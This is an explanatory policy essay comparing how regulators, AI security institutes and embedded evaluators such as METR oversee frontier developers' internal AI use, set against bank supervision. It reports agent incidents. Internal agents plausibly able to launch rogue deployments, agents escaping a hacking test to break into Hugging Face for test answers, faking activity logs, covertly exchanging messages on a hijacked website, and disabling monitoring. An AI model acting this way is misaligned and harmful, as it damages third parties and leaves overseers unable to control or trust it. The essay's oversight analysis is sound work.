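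In their joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, the institutes cautioned that they had tested both models for a limited time and with finite resources. Under those conditions, failing to find a dangerous ability is much weaker evidence than finding one.

### Board papers, risk reports and internal use

The documents that developers described sharing in 2025 were technical, covering safeguards, known weaknesses and the policies that a monitoring system applies. The developers' accounts don't mention board papers, full risk reports or decision memos.

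There are at least three possible explanations for this: the institutes may have asked for such documents and been refused, received them in confidence, or never asked. The last seems most likely for board papers, because the institutes employ security researchers and scientists to find out what a model can do, and minutes would help little with that. But a risk report would help testers choose their tests, and companies could easily have shared one without announcing it. Only a refused request would show that a company had withheld something, and requests are usually private.

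Mythos 5.1 is different because the UK institute is publicly known not to have received the model before its release. A company blog post that omits board papers is not comparable evidence that the institute didn't receive them.

The institutes have probably learned something about models in internal use, since CAISI has evaluated models that remained unreleased. The UK institute's work on Claude Opus 4.5 dealt with internal use more directly. Its researchers simulated an AI laboratory where the model worked as a coding assistant, and looked for signs that it was undermining AI safety research.

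A simulation provides no evidence about the company, including whether anyone at Anthropic reads its monitoring system's alerts. An evaluation of an unreleased model also doesn't show whether the company is already using the model.

### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first, and defended the policy by saying "they're American companies".

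Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a set of American organisations, so the UK institute couldn't wait a few days and test a public version. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models, and the institute reportedly would not get early access to those either, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

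The US administration reversed its request in October, after a 17-day interruption, as the Telegraph first reported (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted, because it has no legal power to compel companies to share models (*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

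Martino Lena used Mythos 5.1 as an example of a decision that depended on a company's good faith. Politico's report suggests that good faith may not have been enough, since Anthropic appeared to be doing what its own government wanted. A British law might not have solved this. It could have left Anthropic with one government demanding the model and another asking it to withhold the model. Anthropic would probably have listened to the government that could do it more damage.

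The episode lasted 17 days, long enough for a developer to release several models. Testing a model before release is valuable mainly because the company can still change its plans. But the UK institute can't order a company to delay a release, and neither can CAISI under its agreements, which NIST describes as driving "voluntary product improvements". If testers find a serious danger and the company disagrees, the company decides whether to release the model.

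### How voluntary is the American system?

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up another voluntary arrangement in the United States. Developers would give the federal government and a group of "trusted partners" access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order bars interpreting this as a licensing or official approval system. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, officials use a classified test to decide which models qualify. The test covers cyberattack and cyberdefence abilities, and its threshold is secret. The White House told companies that, for now, it would not apply the scheme to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

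The administration finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether participating companies have to provide anything besides their models.

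In practice, companies may have little freedom to refuse. In mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which then took its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, whom officials approved one by one. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

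Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, said the programme is voluntary in name, but a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it was applying, and argued that companies need clear rules instead of changing instructions.

CAISI's testers can't delay a release, but other parts of the US government have found ways to do so. The British institute has no such backing against companies based in California. Neither the American nor the British system resembles bank supervision, in which the law sets out what examiners can see and a bank knows which formal steps may follow a bad finding.

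### Does goodwill get officials more than a legal power would?

The best argument for voluntary agreements is that companies are more open with people who can't punish them. A developer that gives CAISI a list of its own weaknesses gets free help from experts. If it had to give the same list to an authority that could fine it 3% of its turnover, its lawyers would want to review the list first, and its engineers might stop writing such lists.

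Voluntary work can also be fast. OpenAI fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report, while Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of voluntary work, because a software flaw is much easier to fix than a badly governed bank, and OpenAI had strong reasons to fix it. Still, OpenAI's engineers could start without anyone first having to establish whether a law applied.

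The UK institute's experience with Anthropic's first Mythos model also supports this argument. A minister told the House of Commons in May 2026 that the institute was one of the few laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic with Mythos (Westminster Brief). The European Commission didn't get access to Mythos until June. Its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, so both bodies relied on persuasion. The institute was more persuasive, probably because it had more technical staff whom the developers respected.

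An institute could keep this kind of relationship with companies even if it had a legal power to demand information. Bank supervisors do most of their work through informal conversations, and banks cooperate partly because they know the supervisor could insist. An institute that rarely used its power might get the same help from companies as it does now, and could use the power if a company stopped helping.

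Voluntary cooperation is also least reliable when officials most need it. Companies will happily let experts attack safeguards they are proud of, but they have reasons to offer a shorter test or none at all when they are rushing to release a model before a competitor or when their staff have just found something alarming. Google gave the UK institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, although the company had joined the Bletchley pledge.

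An institute that depends on developers for access might also hesitate to embarrass them, and outsiders would have trouble knowing whether it had held back. The institutes have published findings that were unwelcome to developers. But a company that can exclude its testers from the next model has some influence over them that a bank doesn't have over its examiners.

### *Guardrails for growth*

British ministers have considered giving the institute a firmer legal basis for some time. In January 2025 the government said it would shortly consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). But when an MP asked that July whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems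 at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). This approach makes sense for an AI product used in a hospital or a bank, but it offers little oversight of a model that only its developer uses, because no hospital or banking regulator would come across it.

On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, about the hack of Hugging Face. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons (2026), *AI safety and ARIA governance*). Three days later Narayan told Parliament that AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests companies' models (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*).

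Another Commons committee, which covers business and science, took evidence on 13 October. It first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on topics including how they work with the institute. Institute staff and senior officials appeared last (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

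In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises the institute's work as "invaluable" but warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

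The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Several of them bear directly on what officials can learn about a developer:

- The government has no statutory powers to obtain access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
- Controls on internal deployment before release, on training and on containment are insufficient.
- Companies have no general duty to report AI incidents.
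- Whistleblowers have insufficient protection.

Another gap is the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes recommendations on all ten gaps and suggests that Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

The gaps in access to models and in information about internal controls need different remedies. If the institute had had the power to demand models, it could have tested Mythos 5.1 in September, provided Anthropic complied. But it would have learned nothing more about how Anthropic's own engineers were using the model, because that requires access to records and staff.

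The committee also acknowledges that most companies developing the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Like the EU, Britain could make access a condition of selling in its market, or it could use its authority over the companies' British offices. A British law would apply more easily to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, than to Anthropic. Governments usually reply to a select committee within two months, which would mean a formal response by mid-January 2027.

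### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has also proposed a more permanent body, an AI Safety Board. He tried to get the bill through the Senate at the end of September 2026, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The Senate can pass a bill quickly, without a recorded vote, only if no senator objects. The episode therefore shows only that the bill would need time for a debate and a vote, which is scarce near an election. It doesn't show how many senators oppose an AI Safety Board.

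Broader negotiations were also going badly. On 29 September, the day the companies signed the White House accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Warner has promised to keep pushing his own bill, but he will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

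## What have independent evaluators seen from inside the companies?

Judging by the public record, private evaluators have seen more of how frontier developers work than any other outsiders, including officials. Their arrangements are the closest thing so far to a trial of supervisory access, although evaluators work by invitation and on terms the companies accept.

### A pilot at four companies

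METR examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without any human's knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the findings for the month from 16 February 2026.

Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. Each company also gave METR non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly progress was speeding up or slowing down. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report covering all four.

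METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Outsiders would have struggled to judge this from the companies' products, because it depended on internal models and how staff supervised them.

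The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier agreements. A company could still leave silently before it had approved any of its information for release, so readers can't tell whether any others started and dropped out besides the four that stayed to the end. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR explicitly noted such changes only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

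METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It contested relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Many careful authors would cut a claim like that. Avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss, since bank supervisors learn a lot by comparing how several banks handle the same risk.

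### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025. For the first review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal materials, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

In a later review, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate and agreed with its conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, which is much the same result a bank examiner would hope for after challenging a risk assessment.

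In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators permanently. He cited banking as a precedent in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The following month, Anthropic announced that METR's team had employee-like access and likened the team to resident bank examiners.

Anthropic gives METR's six-member team company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes but can require it to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic also uses two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture,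 which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI divided the work differently, announcing agreements in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, which develops tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Having four assessors makes OpenAI less dependent on one organisation's skills and judgment. But a problem that falls between their scopes could go unnoticed, whereas a bank examiner who finds something odd in one department can usually follow it into the next.

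Companies' rights over what evaluators publish have varied a good deal, even within a few months. Anthropic could edit the summary that METR (2026) wrote after assessing the Mythos 5.1 model before its release. It could have blocked a review of part of its August risk report altogether, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose. The table compares the main arrangements of 2026:

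| Work | What evaluators could use | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Four companies' internal models and non-public information | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently |
| METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and 10 business days' access to the model | Review and edit the summary |
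| Jurkovic and colleagues' review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | About 15 interviews and extensive internal data | Redact any non-public information |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, November | Whatever each agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

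Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, although it could have blocked the whole document. It then removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment, probably because METR had learned much more by then. The October review relied on a single report, while the November assessment drew on some of the company's most valuable research secrets. If a study consists mostly of non-public data, a right to redact non-public information covers nearly all of it. Deeper access may therefore help evaluators understand a company much better without the public learning much more.

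### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI can improve its successors, a company's models could become much more capable before outsiders or safety staff have time to react.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, starting about two months before the company announced the new terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their total effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

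METR's list of what it received also includes measures from several stages of training, scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the list, which doesn't mention board papers, decision memos or internal audit reports. The assessment is therefore a good trial of access to a company's research data and technical staff, but it provides little evidence of what evaluators would learn from board papers.

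METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this very uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project shared this judgment.

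The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative because Anthropic's models already do so well on them.

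METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thinks factors other than AI influenced the early part of the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Some researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" that this could change soon.

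Internal information substantially affected these conclusions. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models rule out that reading. He also says that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. What the team saw evidently changed its view, although readers can't see most of that evidence.

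Part of the reason is that Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR disclosed the redactions, as its terms allowed, and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. This considerably weakens the public version, because another expert might have read the same evidence differently.

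Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and didn't see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Her own calculation shows how much can depend on those reasons. A model's capabilities grow through both better methods and more computing power, so if capabilities improve twice as fast while computing power grows no faster than before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times as fast.

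Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their labour has to speed up by more than that. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, which gives a speed-up of four to nine times. She then allows for new ideas getting harder to find and arrives at about ten times, though she stresses that this is very uncertain. Readers cannot check how much of the acceleration AI caused. If it was much less than METR believes, the figure would be considerably smaller.

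### What the public risk report left out

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements about this acceleration with what the company had written privately. METR was able to read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report as well as the redacted public one.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

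Anthropic's public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was a defensible summary, because its best estimate was just under two and it suspected that even this was too high. But readers would probably have assumed the figure was well below two, when Anthropic thought it might already be above two.

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra explains it, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic meets the threshold when its capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly attributable to AI. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already met it.

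In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

An official who received only a summary like the public one would have had no reason to ask questions. This is probably the best evidence so far that someone should be able to read the full assessment. Anthropic also deserves some credit for letting METR publish an awkward comparison in this case, when it had the right to redact it.

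### GovAI's design questions

These arrangements grew out of separate negotiations, so they differ in ways that nobody planned. GovAI sets out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before an assessment begins, with options for each:

| Question | Options | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and whether models are aligned | All three at a minimum |
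| How do they gather information? | Through the company's systems, staff and documents | The same access as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
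| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, an oversight body such as the board, or the government | A named senior employee first, then the board or a similar body if a concern is serious or remains unresolved |

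GovAI would let the company redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and would have evaluators say whether the redactions matter to their conclusions. METR did this in November. But competitors could learn a lot from evidence of how fast a company's research is going, so it may be impossible to publish that evidence without helping them. GovAI's rule would stop a company from abusing redactions, but it doesn't help when the company has a good reason for them.

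The question about escalation comes closest to the role of board papers. GovAI suggests that serious or unresolved concerns should go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Evaluators would then be informing the people in charge, as internal auditors do, but they wouldn't necessarily see what else those people had received or how they responded.

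Access to staff could be just as valuable. GovAI expects employees to tell evaluators things in casual conversation that they haven't raised with management. It also thinks evaluators who work alongside staff are more likely to notice when the company's account omits something. METR has also tested Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents, and it worked with Redwood Research to test OpenAI's. The evaluators found several weaknesses in each company's systems.

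### Independence without authority

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. Gyges points to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Accountants with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, though they declined the offer and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. GovAI notes that US law bars some senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work at a bank they have supervised.

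METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for money, however. It took no payment for the assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. It depends on Anthropic more for access. Anthropic could end that access over an unwelcome finding and face no penalty except bad publicity, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could make companies less willing to let it in. Gyges's strongest argument is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

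Private evaluators also can't require a company to show them anything. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check halfway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. The company may have had a good reason, such as limited time or confidentiality. A bank supervisor would have wanted to hear that reason and could still have required the figures.

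The investigation of the Hugging Face hack had a similar limitation. METR and Redwood Research couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, according to GovAI. There was also far too much material for the team to read, so it delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI gave the investigators a fuller set of transcripts when they asked, but it could have declined.

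Evaluators also lack the legal protections that help banks be open with examiners. Courts can order the disclosure of a consultant's findings. For example, a judge made Capital One produce a security firm's report on a data breach. A developer's lawyers may therefore want to keep the most sensitive documents from an evaluator even if its executives trust the evaluator completely.

When METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, it could publish that conclusion but couldn't require Anthropic to correct the public risk report, add safeguards or slow down. Even informal comment is difficult for METR's staff, because its confidentiality policy limits their remarks about AI companies to public information. Bank examiners must also keep information confidential, but they can share it with colleagues who have the power to act on it.

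Publishing a judgment without most of the evidence also does little to settle disagreements among experts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too immature for outsiders to rely on evaluators' private judgment. There are no agreed methods for measuring the danger, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop them. The same argument applies to relying too much on confidential supervision, since officials would be using the same immature science and the public would see even less of their reasoning.

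GovAI wants particularly serious concerns to reach a government body when other channels have failed, but that body would need its own powers to obtain the evidence and respond to it. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the assessment and accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all. But he supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so lawmakers can read the full version.

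## What would outsiders see of AI systems used inside the companies?

METR learned a good deal about the models in use at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it in. Most other outsiders depend on laws and agreements that focus on released products. The table below compares what each of them would learn about a model that only the company's staff use for now.

"Required" means that the company must routinely provide the fact. "Possible" means that the company may volunteer it, or that someone could get it by asking the right question. "Absent" means that neither the rules nor the public record gives reason to expect it. The table leaves out whistleblowers and formal investigations, which could reveal anything but depend on someone coming forward or suspecting a problem. The Illinois column includes the audits that start in 2028, and the last column is for a hypothetical supervisor with a bank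 examiner's access.

| Fact | Public documents | California | New York | Illinois | AI Office | Government institutes | Embedded evaluators | Bank-style supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date staff began using the model | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Absent | Possible | Required |
| How widely they use it | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Absent | Possible | Required |
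| What it may access | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Absent | Possible | Required |
| Capability results | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Required |
| Incidents | Possible | Required if severe | Required if severe | Required if severe | Possible | Possible | Possible | Required |
| Internal dissent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Possible | Possible | Absent | Possible | Required |
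| The board's decision | Absent | Absent | Absent | Possible | Possible | Absent | Absent | Required |

Leaving aside the hypothetical supervisor, a severe incident is the only thing in the table that a company has to report. Regulators might learn almost everything else, but their powers to find out differ greatly. The Commission could demand most of these facts and fine a company for refusing, provided that the AI Act covers the model and someone thinks to ask. An official in California can't demand them and would have to rely on the company's summary to mention them.

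Testers at government institutes may know more about what a model can do than anyone else outside the company, but they probably don't know how many of the company's engineers are already using it.

The last column shows what a supervisor would have a right to see, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had similar rights. The word "Required" is also too strong for dissent that nobody wrote down.

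The state summaries could discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company has an incentive to assess risks less often or less rigorously if it has to report only when it assesses a risk and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment.

### A model that staff start using in January

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU code of practice and is subject to all three state laws. It lets its engineers start using a new model on 10 January 2027 and releases the model on 1 June, 142 days later. The developer doesn't have to tell any authority on 10 January that its engineers have started using it.

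The European Commission would probably hear of the model first. The developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that training will cross the EU's computing threshold, which could be in autumn 2026. If the company reports at the end of each quarter, California would get its first summary on 31 March, 80 days after the engineers started. The table shows what each authority would know at three points, assuming nothing goes badly wrong.

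| Who | On 1 March, day 50 | By 30 June, after the release | By 31 December, if the company never releases the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The company's safety framework, but nothing about this model | A report on the model, which state law requires at release | Nothing more, unless the company volunteers it |
| California | Nothing about this model, unless an early assessment went into a December summary | Summaries on 31 March and 30 June | Four summaries |
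| New York | Who the company is, from its disclosure statement | The same two summaries | Four summaries, if the law covers the model |
| Illinois | Who the company is, from its disclosure statement | The same two summaries | Four summaries, with audits starting the next year |
| AI Office | That the model exists and how the company says it manages risk in general | A detailed model report, by 1 June or at the latest 22 June | The company's general procedures, and the model's existence if the company accepted a duty to notify |
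| Government institutes | The model's abilities, if the company offered a test | Perhaps more tests, with US officials getting access from 2 May at the earliest under the voluntary federal scheme | The model's abilities, if the company offered a test |

An embedded evaluator with broad access would probably know by 1 March that engineers were using the model and for what. A bank-style supervisor could also have read the decision to approve it, including any objections. The release would make little difference to either of them.

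The wait in California could be longer than 80 days. If the company chose to report every six months, its first summary could arrive on 30 June, 29 days after the model's public release. Even a company that reported in March could leave the model out if it hadn't finished its assessment.

Kwon and Casper point out that New York's law is further limited to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A company with all its engineers and servers in California could argue that the law didn't cover its model until customers in New York began using it.

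If the company never releases the model, California would have four short summaries by the end of the year, while the EU's AI Office might have no assessment of the model because its model report is due only on release.

### Who told whom about the Hugging Face hack?

The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real test of these arrangements, because outsiders had never used the model mainly responsible. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. AI agents running on the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI (2026) describes the other as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

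According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had also told law enforcement.

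OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to notice strange behaviour in its own test. On 20 July it found evidence linking its models to the attack and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. Hugging Face and the police therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its models had carried it out.

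California officials said in August that the hack fell below the state's reporting threshold. In July, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI had compared it with the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Since the hack injured nobody, only the provision about models that deceive their developers could apply. They thought the exclusion for tests arguably didn't rule out that provision, but they cautioned that the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and that a hack that did limited financial damage might not demonstrate materially greater catastrophic risk.

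Arnold and Llerena object that the definition depends on whether a model was being deceptive, which usually can't be known until someone investigates the incident. A report to the state is supposed to help start that investigation. The dates support their objection. If the 15-day deadline had applied from 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August. METR's finding that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs came out in late August, according to Mission Local. OpenAI may have known sooner, but California had no report to examine.

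GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the hack, but doesn't give the date or describe what the notice contained. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to send one. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duty to report serious incidents begins once a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI had never done with the prototype. That argument wouldn't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already on sale in Europe.

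Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* is mainly about a separate incident, discovered by outside researchers, in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused German website and used it to exchange messages, leaving about 18,000 posts over two months. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but, according to the article, didn't disclose when. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident without undue delay, as the AI Act requires. The agents did no measurable harm, so it isn't clear that the code of practice set any deadline.

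### What the investigations left out

The published accounts of the Hugging Face hack contain much more about the models than about OpenAI's decisions. One decision they do describe followed an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says its on-call staff investigated activity connected with the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents.

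IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* suggests that Congress ask what rules OpenAI has for telling its leadership, the victims and the government about an incident, and whether staff followed them. METR and Redwood Research were in a good position to find out, but OpenAI's terms prevented them from looking into this. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards had been or whether it had acted appropriately on what it knew.

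A bank-style supervisor could have read the June alert, the advice to continue and whatever reached the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says it briefed that committee regularly after the hack, but this doesn't show whether the directors had heard about the earlier signals. The supervisor might have agreed with the on-call staff, but it would have judged whether OpenAI had missed a warning without working for OpenAI or under terms OpenAI had set.

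Officials have since tried more confrontational ways to get answers. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes and give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

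The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. If Bonta is right, even an official with a subpoena and a well-publicised incident to investigate had trouble getting what he wanted.

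Bonta's complaint also relies on what OpenAI has published about itself. It mentions the company's October disclosure that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Officials would want to know this sort of fact about internal deployment, and it became public because the company chose to publish it.

### Would better incident reporting be enough?

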